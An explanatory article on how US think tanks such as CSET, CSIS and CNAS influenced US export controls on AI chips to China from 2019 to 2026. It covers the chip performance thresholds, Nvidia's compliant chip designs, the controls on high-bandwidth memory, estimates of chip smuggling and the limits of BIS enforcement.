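# How think tanks have shaped US export controls on AI chips

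## From research papers to the first AI chip rule, 2019 to 2022

US export controls on AI chips limit who abroad can buy the processors used to train and run artificial intelligence systems. On October 7, 2022, the government issued the first such rule to cover a whole country, cutting off sales of the most powerful chips to China. Officials have since tightened, loosened and rewritten the controls. By the time of the 2022 rule, think tanks (research institutes that write for policymakers) had been publishing on the subject for three years, and several of their researchers were working in the White House. This timing alone doesn't establish how much their work caused the policy.

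The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Exporters need a license from BIS before shipping a controlled item to certain countries or buyers. BIS reviews some applications case by case and others under a presumption of denial, which means it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve them.

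BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names organizations that may not receive controlled US items without a license. In 2019 the first Trump administration added the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, but the results were disappointing. Suppliers reasoned that goods made outside the United States were not US exports, as Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) recalls in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials. In 2020 the administration turned to the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. BIS could now stop the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC from selling chips to Huawei even if the chips had never entered the United States.

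BIS can act quickly by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented and which the agency can revise afterwards. It issued the October 2022 controls this way, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2022), which both imposed the new restrictions and requested comments on them.

A rule of this kind has to state in technical terms which chips and machines it covers. If the threshold is too low, the rule restricts ordinary commerce, and if it is too high, chip designers can stay just below it. Thea Kendler, who was assistant secretary for export administration at BIS under President Biden, told The Wire China that setting the threshold was "a fraught process" and that officials had to keep updating it as their information changed. The companies that know most about chips also have the most to lose from a strict rule.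 BIS is short of money too. Ben Buchanan, a scholar who came to the Biden White House from Georgetown University and worked on the controls, has said that the best argument against them would have been that the government could not enforce them with a chronically underfunded BIS, though he rejects that argument. This leaves room for outside analysts who don't sell chips and have time to read Chinese procurement notices.

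Five kinds of evidence bear on whether BIS or the White House acted because of those analysts. They are listed roughly from the strongest to the weakest.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| An official's account | Which people and ideas mattered inside the government | Officials who once wrote the papers have a reason to credit them |
| A citation in a rule | BIS knew the work and was willing to lean on it in public | An agency can cite a study in defense of a decision it has already made |
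| A move of staff into government | The author of an idea had a hand in the decision | The administration may have hired people who already agreed with it |
| A comment filed with BIS | The argument reached the agency | Delivery is not persuasion, and companies file comments too |
| Resemblance | The proposal came first and the rule looks like it | Several people can arrive at the same idea separately |

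Comments are the easiest of these to find and to overrate. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies filed one in May 2025 that described how Beijing uses AI to gain military strength and global market share (FDD 2025). The filing proves that BIS received the argument, but it would take a change in the rule or a statement from an official to show that anyone there acted on it.

### What the early papers proposed

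The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) opened at Georgetown in January 2019 under Jason Matheny and planned to spend its first two years on AI and advanced computing. That July, Buchanan (2019), in *Export Control Reform Implementation*, gave the Senate Banking Committee an early version of the argument. He said that modern AI rests on data, algorithms and computing power, and that export controls suit the first two badly, because companies already guard their data and researchers post their algorithms online, where decades of attempts to control computer code have mostly failed. Computing power, he said, comes from hardware, which is tangible and easier to manage. Buchanan thought that if controls had a place in AI at all, it was on the hardware and probably on chipmaking machines, and then only if allies joined in. He later expanded the three-part framework in CSET's *The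 AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a primer for policymakers.

His colleague Carrick Flynn considered each option in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) and put chipmaking equipment at the top. American firms held 47 percent of the world market for it, Japanese firms 30 percent and Dutch firms 17 percent. Only one company built the most advanced photolithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. It made a few dozen a year at about $116 million each, and machines so rare and large are hard to smuggle or copy.

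Flynn reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the chips themselves. He argued that a broad ban on selling AI chips, without earlier controls on equipment, would push China to make its own, and the United States would lose both the sales and the influence that came with them. His evidence was a single case, the TaihuLight supercomputer. Export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for it, so China used a locally designed processor instead, and TaihuLight was then the fastest computer in the world for two years. Flynn added that China may have made that processor with imported equipment. If so, the case supports controlling equipment first, since the government had restricted only the chip.

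Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) gave figures for the equipment strategy. Equipment makes up as much as 80 percent of the cost of building a chip factory. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands controlled over 90 percent of the supply, and China made about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn proposed that the three countries presumptively refuse licenses for the chokepoint machines, beginning with photolithography tools able to make transistors of 45 nanometers or smaller. The best chips of 2020 had 5-nanometer transistors, so the proposal also covered tools for making much less advanced chips. They projected that as China's existing machines wore out, its share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 percent to 10.6 percent, or from 3 percent to 0.2 percent with extra weight for advanced chips.

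Those last figures show what China would have left after losing all of its capacity at 45 nanometers and below. They therefore measure the benefit if the controls work completely, without estimating how likely that is. Khan and Flynn's reassurance to toolmakers that they would lose little revenue in the long run likewise depends on other countries building the factories that China could not.

Their paper also recommends that the United States and its partners keep exporting chips to China "for peaceful commercial purposes" but refuse them to the military and the surveillance apparatus. It argues that continued sales would deprive Chinese chip factories of domestic customers, and that China's continued dependence on imports would let democracies set conditions on how it used the chips, covering human rights as well as weapons.

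Tarun Chhabra's published position that year was much the same. He and four others wrote *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020), a plan for working with allies on AI. The third of its ten initiatives was to "exploit hardware chokepoints". Under the plan, the United States would coordinate equipment controls with the Netherlands and Japan. It would then agree with Taiwan and South Korea on the terms on which all three would sell leading AI chips to China, so the plan allowed for some sales.

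Buchanan went a little further in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020. His essay, available in full in Al Majalla as *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, mentions "choking off the chip supply" as a way for the United States and its allies to slow China's AI development. But he too worried that a lack of Western competition would help China build up its own industry, and he judged limits on equipment the most promising course. CSET's other work took the same position. *Multilateral Controls on Hardware Chokepoints* recommended a bar on advanced equipment but only targeted controls on chips, and the goal in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* was again to keep China dependent on imported advanced chips.

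CSIS's *AI Export Controls for National Security*, a blog post from the same period, also identified chipmaking equipment as perhaps the best opportunity for control. The Trump administration had already pressed the Netherlands in 2018, the year before CSET opened, to block the sale of a $150 million chipmaking machine to China. The papers therefore supplied figures and a rationale for equipment controls that officials had already begun to pursue.

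### From equipment to the chips themselves

By 2021 Matheny, Chhabra, Khan and Buchanan had joined the Biden administration, where they and other former CSET staff worked at the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Chris McGuire, who had led research at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, also joined. Congress had created the commission, which recommended export controls on China in a 750-page report in 2021. Allen told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential institutions outside government on the controls. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy who got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to support it.

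The newcomers already had instructions during the transition to start with controls on chipmaking equipment, as the 2020 papers had recommended. The government later extended that plan to AI chips and applied the foreign direct product rule so that companies in other countries could not fill the orders instead.

The reasons the plan grew are less well documented than the growth itself. The fullest explanation comes from Buchanan in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview recorded in late 2025. He points to two events in 2020. Researchers who later founded the AI company Anthropic published the "scaling laws," which showed that AI performance improved predictably as computing power grew, and OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that bore them out. This evidence convinced Buchanan and others on their way into the administration. It could also weaken the case for keeping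 China dependent on foreign chips. If computing power drives AI progress, each shipment of advanced chips gives China some of the capability itself, and the leverage the seller keeps may no longer justify the sale.

Timing also mattered. Nvidia was preparing full production of its H100, then its most powerful chip, in 2022, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. That August they privately told Nvidia that it would need licenses for the H100 and the older A100. On September 16 National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said in a speech that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible." Khan and Flynn had written about keeping China a dependent customer, but Sullivan's goal left little reason to keep selling to China.

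Three months after the rule, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2023) described the new policy as a bet that impairing China's capabilities now was worth more than keeping leverage for later. Its analysts thought the bet was sound in the short term but much shakier after that, because chokepoints weaken with time.

The policy also reversed the priorities of the 2020 papers. Flynn had made equipment controls the condition for any chip controls, and he and the other writers all wanted allies to take part. In October 2022 BIS restricted chips and equipment together, before the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to anything; they agreed in January 2023. Buchanan says in the ChinaTalk interview that the government used the foreign direct product rule to impose something like a blanket ban on chips, but negotiated with the Dutch and the Japanese over equipment. His interviewer, Jordan Schneider,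 cited a chart in which exports of chipmaking equipment to China doubled after the controls. The policy was therefore harsher on chips, which Flynn had called "not yet a promising target", than on equipment, which CSET had ranked first. Buchanan now says a blanket ban on equipment was the more aggressive option open to the administration.

Buchanan's account is strong evidence that the group's ideas reached the people who decided, but weaker evidence of how much those ideas mattered compared with other factors, since he is describing his own success. He doesn't claim that the papers by themselves produced the controls. He says that many of the group had written up the theory in 2019 and 2020, and that the theory was the easy part. He remembers making a point in a meeting and hearing a colleague congratulate "Professor Buchanan" on working out the theory, when the people there were trying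 to put it into practice. That took almost two years of negotiation among departments, with Sullivan's backing. The president told his staff to "go for the jugular" in competition with China more broadly, but he asked for the controls to be narrow and surgical.

### "Silicon Twist" and the rule of October 2022

Selling chips to Chinese companies but not to the Chinese military works only if someone can tell the two apart. The 2020 papers left open whether anyone could, and in June 2022 a CSET team led by Ryan Fedasiuk published the best evidence then available on the question.

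CSET's *Silicon Twist* draws on 66,000 purchase records that Chinese military units and state-owned defense companies published in 2020. The researchers searched them for orders of AI chips, including high-end graphics processors and other chips useful for training AI systems. They found 24 contracts for 97 individual chips. Nearly all were American designs, from Nvidia, Xilinx, Intel and Microsemi, and the researchers found no public orders for high-end AI chips from Chinese designers.

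The team then checked the seven Chinese vendors that had supplied the military. None appeared on any US list of restricted buyers, and probably none of the 97 chips would have needed an export license from any government. The military also bought finished AI systems from Chinese universities and private companies. These suppliers bought US-designed chips themselves and mostly fell outside the rules on military buyers. If the US listed vendors one by one, new ones would keep taking their place.

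The sample includes only 97 chips and covers only what the Chinese military chose to publish in a single year. It cannot show how much computing power the military had or how the military used it. But it does show how the chips reached the military, which was all Fedasiuk's team needed to discredit controls on named buyers. CSET has since studied military purchasing using larger sets of documents, most recently in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026).

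Fedasiuk and his co-authors recommended that Congress authorize, and the Commerce Department design, controls based on a chip's physical and technical characteristics, regardless of the buyer. Fedasiuk told FedScoop, a news site on government technology, that such authority would give BIS "much more latitude to act at its own initiative." He and his co-authors also wanted Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the chips come from, to take part. In the summary that CSET published, they warned that an embargo on AI chips for China would alienate regional partners and endanger the long-term viability of the US chip industry. They left open whether the United States should try to manage the Chinese military's access to the chips at all, because there were too many unknowns to answer with confidence.

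Four months later BIS did roughly half of this. The October rule defined the chips it covered by technical thresholds, as Fedasiuk's team had proposed, and BIS gave a military reason for it. A memo from the law firm Thompson Hine, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), quotes the agency on China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications." But the rule set a presumption of denial for all buyers in China. CNAS (2023) complained that this included buyers with benign commercial uses, and called the controls too blunt to last. For chips above the threshold, the rule came very close to the embargo that *Silicon Twist* had warned against. BIS also acted without waiting for Congress or allies. A former Commerce official told The Wire China that the White House team took the existing statutes and "stretched the rubber band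 as far as it could go."

*Silicon Twist* cannot have been a draft that the government toughened, at least for the main decision, because Biden had signed off on the controls by early 2022, months before the study appeared. At a Christmas party in 2021, Sullivan was already talking about using the foreign direct product rule against China, and asked why the government should not do the same to Russia. Former CSET colleagues in the White House may have known of the research before it came out, but nothing public shows that they did. The evidence so far shows only that the study and the rule partly resemble each other.

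The study's evidence supports a wider ban than the study recommended. If BIS cannot tell military buyers from civilian ones, and civilian buyers pass systems on to the military, then a control on chip features that still lets approved customers buy will allow systems to reach the military in the same ways as the old control. The study argued against an embargo because it would damage alliances and reduce the industry's revenue. The administration considered the same trade-off and decided to accept that damage.

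### The dispute over funding and independence

The early papers came from a small group of people who read one another's drafts. Flynn thanked Matheny and Khan in his acknowledgments, and Chhabra and his co-authors thanked Matheny, Khan and Teddy Collins. Buchanan names Chhabra, McGuire, Khan, Collins and himself as the handful of people who arrived at the White House in 2021 with convictions about computing power. CSET had started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much of the research on catastrophic risks from AI.

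Together, these facts make a serious objection. One donor paid to build an institution around one view of AI, that computing power decides who leads and that the United States should hold on to it. Its staff then moved into the offices that could turn that view into law. People who gave more weight to trade, or to the research that chip sales pay for, had to argue from outside, often after decisions had been made. Nvidia was caught off guard in 2022, and the interim final rule took effect before anyone could comment.

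Defenders of the controls reply that the policy had other roots. The Trump administration had already acted against Huawei, SMIC (China's leading chipmaker) and Dutch equipment sales, and those actions required no theory of advanced AI. Khan and Flynn based their argument on weapons, surveillance and human rights. Buchanan says that the White House justified the chip controls by citing nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and that they made sense without any assumption about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area. Republicans in Congress, who had no obligation to CSET's donor, welcomed the rule and asked for more controls.

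The reply answers the cruder version of the objection. A grant is not evidence that the donor chose the conclusions, and the conclusions CSET published were milder than what the government did. The reply is less convincing on how much influence the group had. Trump's officials had mostly targeted particular companies and machines. Denying AI computing power to a whole country was a different idea, and in 2021 few people in Washington outside this group advocated it. Without them, the government would probably still have restricted Chinese chipmaking in some way, but it probably would not have banned advanced AI chips for every buyer in China almost two months before the release of ChatGPT.

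## Where to draw the line between chips, 2022 to 2024

On October 11, 2022, four days after BIS announced its rule on AI chips, CSIS published Gregory Allen's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*. Before joining CSIS, Allen had directed strategy and policy at the Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. His paper came too late to shape the 2022 rule, but it could have shaped later ones because it explained the purpose of the controls and listed gaps that BIS might close.

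In early September, a month before the rule came out, the public learned part of the policy when Nvidia and AMD, the leading American designers of AI chips, disclosed that they would need licenses to sell their best products to China. Critics called this self-defeating. Chinese chip designers had few customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and the lack of customers kept them from catching up. They argued that a ban on American chips would break that cycle by sending Chinese buyers to Chinese suppliers. Flynn had made nearly the same argument at CSET in 2020.

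Allen thought the reasoning was sound but that it applied only to a ban on chips alone. The October rule had four parts, and each one closed a way around the one before:

1. Chips. The near-total ban on selling the most powerful AI chips in China extends even to American companies that run data centers there.
2. Design software. Three companies, with most of their staff in the United States, dominate the software that engineers use to lay out a modern chip. A Chinese designer might pirate it, but under the foreign direct product rule no factory in the world that relies on American equipment may make the resulting high-end AI chip.
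3. Chipmaking equipment. Chinese factories lose access to American machines for making processors at about 16 nanometers or better. Factories already working at that level also lose many less advanced tools, along with spare parts and visits from the supplier's technicians.
4. Equipment components. Chinese toolmakers can't buy American parts to build machines of their own.

Allen also defended applying the controls to every buyer in China. He cited the 2015 ban on selling Intel's Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centers, which Flynn had used as a warning against chip controls. Allen pointed out that after the ban, China's National University of Defense Technology kept building leading supercomputers with Xeons it got through shell companies. His example supports CSET's earlier proposal to control chips by their features, regardless of the buyer.

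The answer to the critics depends on the equipment controls working, and their record is mixed. SMIC was making 7-nanometer chips before the rule, and in September 2023 Huawei released a phone that contained one. A few months later, Allen told The Wire China that the result was the worst of all possible worlds, because much of the equipment the government wanted to withhold had reached China anyway, while the threats had scared China into speeding up its search for replacements.

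But the controls did slow SMIC down. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometer wafers (the silicon discs that are cut into chips) a month, but in December 2024 it was still producing only in the low tens of thousands. The critics were right that Chinese companies would turn to Huawei's chips, but less accurate about how many chips Chinese factories could supply.

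### The 2022 test and Nvidia's A800

Allen gave the threshold for a controlled chip as 300 trillion operations per second and a connection speed of 600 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a license only if it reached both figures. The 300 figure appears in the rule only as an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the limit at 4,800, which it calculated by multiplying a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the bit length of each operation.

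Bit length is the number of binary digits in the values a chip calculates with. Chips can usually perform more operations per second on shorter values, so multiplying operations per second by bit length puts different kinds of chips on one scale. A chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second (300 × 16) or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second (600 × 8). Allen's figure is therefore correct for 16-bit operations, but a chip that worked only in 8 bits could have performed twice as many operations per second before reaching the limit.

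The second condition measured how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips. Companies train large AI models on thousands of chips that constantly share their results. A fast chip with slow connections, like the one in a video game console, seemed much less useful for this. The condition let BIS leave consumer products uncontrolled. In his paper, Allen called the policy "astutely targeted", and none of the six gaps he listed concerned the test itself.

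Nvidia found the weakness in the rule within weeks. Its A100 met both conditions for control, because it performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 4,992, and connects to other chips at 600 gigabytes per second. For Chinese customers Nvidia introduced the A800, which had the same computing power and score but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Because the A800 didn't meet the second condition, Nvidia could sell it in China without a license. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* reports that Nvidia later did the same with the more powerful H100, whose Chinese version, the H800, had a connection speed of 300 gigabytes per second.

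Allen gives the fullest account of why the government missed this in *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a subcommittee of the House Science Committee. Government sources told him that officials had expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a much weaker chip from 2017. The officials knew Nvidia might design a new chip to pass one half of the test, but they assumed this would take the usual several years. Instead, Nvidia slowed the connections on A100s it had already made. It could do this because it builds spare circuits into its chips, so that a small manufacturing defect won't ruin them, and can switch parts off afterwards by blowing tiny fuses.

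Former officials told Allen that the government understood by December 2022 that the policy would not work as intended. BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to October 31, 2023 exceeded $9 billion, though that total doesn't separate out the A800 and H800. Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, said it had enough of the two chips to last several years.

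The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that it had trained its V3 model on H800s, in a final run of about 2.8 million chip-hours. Many of DeepSeek's engineering methods get the most out of chips with slow connections, which suggests that it did use H800s and that the 2022 rule made training harder. DeepSeek's engineers were able to work around that difficulty.

Outside analysts explained this failure to the public, but there is little sign that they revealed it to the government. CNAS's *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, published in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023, described the controls as a ban based on fixed performance thresholds and warned that Chinese organizations were getting past it. Its main examples were smuggling and renting chips through cloud services. If Allen's sources are right, officials had known about the A800 problem for six months by then. Allen published his account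 of the fuses a year and a half after BIS had corrected the rule. His sources were unnamed, and former officials may prefer a story in which they saw the mistake early and the bureaucracy was slow.

### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 BIS dropped connection speed from the test. It kept the 4,800 limit, now as a measure of total processing performance (TPP), and added a second measure, performance density:

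TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's processing silicon, in square millimeters

The density threshold guards against a different workaround. If BIS had controlled only chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, a Chinese company could have bought several smaller chips and linked them. Three chips with a TPP of 2,000 each, for example, would together offer 6,000, well over the limit. If each chip had 300 square millimeters of silicon, its density would be about 6.7, high enough to be controlled under the new rule. A chip that spreads the same 2,000 over 800 square millimeters has a density of 2.5 and is not controlled, because a buyer would need far more silicon to get the same computing power.

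The Bureau of Industry and Security set two levels of control for data-center chips:

| Level | First way to qualify | Second way to qualify | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP of 4,800 or more | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density of 5.92 or more | License required, with a presumption of denial |
| Lower | TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800, with density from 1.6 up to 5.92 | TPP of 1,600 or more, with density from 3.2 up to 5.92 | Seller notifies BIS and may ship if the government raises no objection within 25 days |

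Chips for other uses, such as gaming, stay outside these controls if their TPP is below 4,800. Above that, sellers can use the notification process. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes the change as a cut in the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 1,600, but the lower threshold applies only to chips that also meet a density threshold.

The A800 falls in the new rule's upper level whatever its connection speed, because its TPP is 4,992, the same as the A100's. The H800 falls there too.

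Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368, on about 814 square millimeters of silicon, which gives it a density of about 2.9. The H20 misses the first route into the lower level because its TPP is 32 short of 2,400, and the second because its density is below 3.2. By this arithmetic, it fell just below the lower level and Nvidia could ship it without notifying anyone, though Allen told The Wire China in the months after the update that the H20 sat at the top of a "gray zone" in which BIS could still block sales.

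Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in December 2023 that if Nvidia redesigned a chip around a particular line and it allowed China to do AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." A year later the H20 was still legal. The new rule had at least forced Nvidia to give up about half the computing power of the A800, whereas the old one had reduced only connection speed. But TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H20 has fast memory, which matters a great deal for running a finished model for users. Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch AI argued that, compared with Nvidia's best chips, the H20 was much worse value for training but comparable value for running models, and he recommended a ban. The dispute over H20 sales reached a critical point in 2025.

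### The reasons BIS gave

BIS said in the preamble to the 2023 rule that it had learned from open-source reporting, public comments and the intelligence community that chips below the old limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It had received 43 comments on the 2022 rule, which it sorted into 78 topics, and it answered each one. But it called every author "a commenter" and named no think tank in those answers or in its reasons for the new thresholds.

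Some of the anonymous arguments sound as if policy researchers wrote them. One commenter cited research showing that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China, which US controls would hardly affect. BIS replied that this might be true of certain weapons, but that hypersonic missiles and the supercomputers used in weapons design needed advanced chips. Another commenter warned that pressure on China to stay at the frontier of AI would grow as foreign chips improved. BIS acknowledged the point but didn't say whether it had changed anything in response.

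Industry had the clearest outside influence on the formula. Commenters complained that the 2022 rule had never defined an "operation", so two companies could calculate different scores for the same chip. BIS agreed and worked out the TPP calculation with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, one of the panels it uses to consult companies. In one answer in the preamble, BIS says that it "retains" the connection-speed measure, but the new thresholds leave that measure out. The wording appears to be left over from an earlier draft.

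The strongest evidence of a think tank's influence is in the rules on who may buy the chips. In October 2022, Allen listed gaps in the controls, starting with their failure to cover Chinese-owned companies outside China. He suggested that Chinese cloud providers could buy extra chips for their foreign data centers and send the surplus home. A year later, BIS extended the controls to companies headquartered in China wherever they operate, citing "credible open source reporting" that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. Allen had publicly described the problem before BIS acted, but BIS didn't say whose reporting it meant and could equally have been responding to the purchases themselves.

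Allen also suggested two reasons why the administration tightened the limits so much. The original rule had aimed to freeze China at roughly the technology of early 2020 and let the gap widen with time. Officials may have found that their thresholds had never fitted that goal, or they may have changed the goal because the success of ChatGPT convinced them that they had less time than they thought.

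### Memory, and the problem of ordinary processors

On December 2, 2024, BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. A processor is idle while it waits for data, and this memory can deliver data more than 100 times as fast as traditional memory. One industry analyst estimated that it accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply nearly all of it. Huawei had been buying it from them legally for its own AI chips.

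BIS again needed a numerical threshold, and it based this one on memory bandwidth density, which is the gigabytes a stack can transfer per second divided by its area in square millimeters. Anything above 3.3 needs a license, with a presumption of denial for China. In practice, this allows HBM2, which dates from 2016, under strict conditions on the buyer and blocks every later generation. Officials confirmed to CSIS that they had intended this.

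The rule exempts memory permanently attached to a processor. The H20 carries HBM3, two steps beyond what Huawei could now buy legally. The chip remained legal because BIS had not changed the TPP and density limits. Allen observed that this would help Nvidia against its Chinese rivals.

He thought that cutting off China's access to this memory would be a devastating blow to its AI ambitions, but he doubted that the rule would do this. The two Chinese companies with credible plans to make the memory at home were CXMT and XMC. CXMT was not on the Entity List, and XMC was on it but benefited from a new license exception. Above all, the rule came late. Reuters reported in July 2024 that BIS was likely to restrict the memory, and Chinese companies were stockpiling it by early August, four months before the rule.

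CXMT had reportedly begun buying the necessary equipment even earlier, in February, shortly after American commentators suggested that memory was the logical next target. If CXMT was reacting to them, analysts who propose controls in public also give China time to prepare. The timing doesn't prove that it was, since CXMT also had commercial reasons to expand. Allen mostly blamed the government. He told Congress that some agencies want a surprise attack and others want no attack, so "they compromise on attack without the surprise", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Should Make Better Use of Chip Export Control Authorities* (2025).

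A fixed threshold can also catch products nobody meant to restrict. In August 2024, Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love of CSET asked whether the limits on AI chips also applied to central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in nearly every computer. CPU designers increasingly add circuits for AI calculations, which raise a chip's TPP, and the exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 doesn't cover those sold for data centers. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* reported that BIS had not said whether it intended the limits to cover CPUs.

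The CSET researchers thought that exempting CPUs would give China more chips on which to run AI systems. But if BIS restricted them, Chinese CPU designers would pick up the customers that American companies lost and could use the revenue to catch up. The researchers expected the incentive to replace American CPUs to grow as more of those CPUs crossed the thresholds. Critics had made a similar prediction about AI chips in September 2022, and Allen's answer to them depended on keeping advanced manufacturing out of China's reach.

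## Smuggling, enforcement and worldwide licensing, 2023 to 2026

The thresholds of 2022 and 2023 determined which chips Nvidia could sell to buyers in China. They did little to prevent diversion, the movement of legally exported chips, including by smuggling, to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them. For example, a company in Malaysia could order H100s and ship them on to Shenzhen.

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), published the same month as the revised rule, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald tried to estimate how many AI chips were being smuggled into China. They had little evidence beyond reports from Shenzhen's underground markets and a video of someone who seemed to have obtained four H100s. Their best guess for 2023 was hundreds of chips, or possibly the low thousands. They also gave even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would bring in more than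 12,500 chips in 2024.

Twenty months later, Grunewald and Fist (2025) raised their estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*. They estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median is eleven times the midpoint of their earlier forecast. If the range is right, smuggled chips supplied between 1 and 40 percent of the AI training compute China acquired that year.

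Journalists supplied most of the new evidence. In 2023 they found dealers moving tens of chips at a time, and by 2024 they were finding orders for thousands. The Information, a news site, traced one order of about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. A Malaysian broker helped the Chinese buyer set up a local shell company with its own website, then rented data center space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later.

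### How the model reaches 140,000

Grunewald and Fist modeled two routes into China using a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a value for each unknown from a plausible range, multiplies the values together and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is the estimate.

| Route | Unknown | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies that buy from resellers | Vendors selling into China | 38 to 150 | About 70 sellers advertising online, roughly halved and doubled |
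| | Chips per vendor per month | 17 to 1,000 | News reports of sales |
| Cloud companies that buy from manufacturers | Companies acting as fronts | 1 to 10 | At most a quarter of the mid-tier providers in a country |
| | Chips per company per year | 10,000 to 100,000 | A judgment about how large an order can be without attracting the press |
| | Share sent on to China | 40 to 99 percent | A judgment about how empty a data center can look |

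They gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell companies mattered, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

A reader can roughly reproduce the result by hand. The geometric midpoints of the first two ranges are about 75 vendors and 130 chips a month per vendor, which comes to 117,000 chips a year before counting cloud companies. The result therefore depends heavily on how much a typical vendor sells, which is the weakest input. Grunewald and Fist's tally of news reports suggests an average of about 200 chips per vendor per year, or 17 a month, which they use as the bottom of their range. They justify the much higher top by pointing to single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips, and to professional smugglers whom reporters may have missed. This is reasonable, but if the average in the reports were correct, 75 vendors would have sold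 15,000 chips that year, about a tenth of the median.

The vendor count is also uncertain. Wall Street Journal reporters had found the 70 sellers but could verify only 25. Grunewald and Fist themselves found 132 listings on three Chinese marketplaces. The advertised stock implied about 100,000 H100s, but they warn that some listings were probably fake. They also concede that they modeled how smuggling could succeed rather than how it could fail. They usually call the result a distribution of possible outcomes, but in one passage they write that the evidence "strongly suggests" at least 100,000 smuggled chips, a stronger claim than these inputs support.

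Later criminal cases offer a partial test. Associated Press' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) describes a ring in Texas that allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. It also reports that prosecutors charged three people tied to a California company with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of servers. Vietnam Star values the chips in an earlier set of Justice Department investigations at more than $160 million, and AppleInsider's *Nvidia's chip smuggling scandal goes deeper than Jensen Huang* (2026) puts another case at $2.5 billion. At $50,000 a chip, the price in The Information's example, those sums would buy about 3,200 and 50,000 chips.

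Cases of that size make the low end of the 2025 range hard to believe, unless most of the trade took place after 2024. They don't confirm the median, because the alleged schemes may have spanned more than one calendar year and an indictment doesn't prove the charges.

The best-known investigation concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought chips from Nvidia. *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026) reports an allegation that a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive helped at least $7.5 billion in chips reach China. American authorities are conducting a criminal investigation. Singapore questioned the former executive last year but, according to the Associated Press, did not find enough evidence to charge her. If the allegation is true, one cloud company may have moved as many chips as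 the model's median estimate for all smugglers in 2024, by a route to which Grunewald and Fist gave only a 20 percent chance.

### BIS's budget and the plans for tracking chips

Before the 2024 election, Allen argued that the government had given BIS a task far beyond its means. In CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, he wrote that the agency had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to police hundreds of technologies, including semiconductors. Grunewald and Fist added that only about $55 million of the budget went to enforcement. A single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, and BIS reportedly had two Mandarin speakers on staff in May 2024. Three smuggling cases alone had probably earned about $140 million in profit. Comparing those profits with BIS's budget exaggerates the mismatch, because smugglers don't spend all their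 profits on evading BIS, but the staffing figures alone strongly support Allen's argument.

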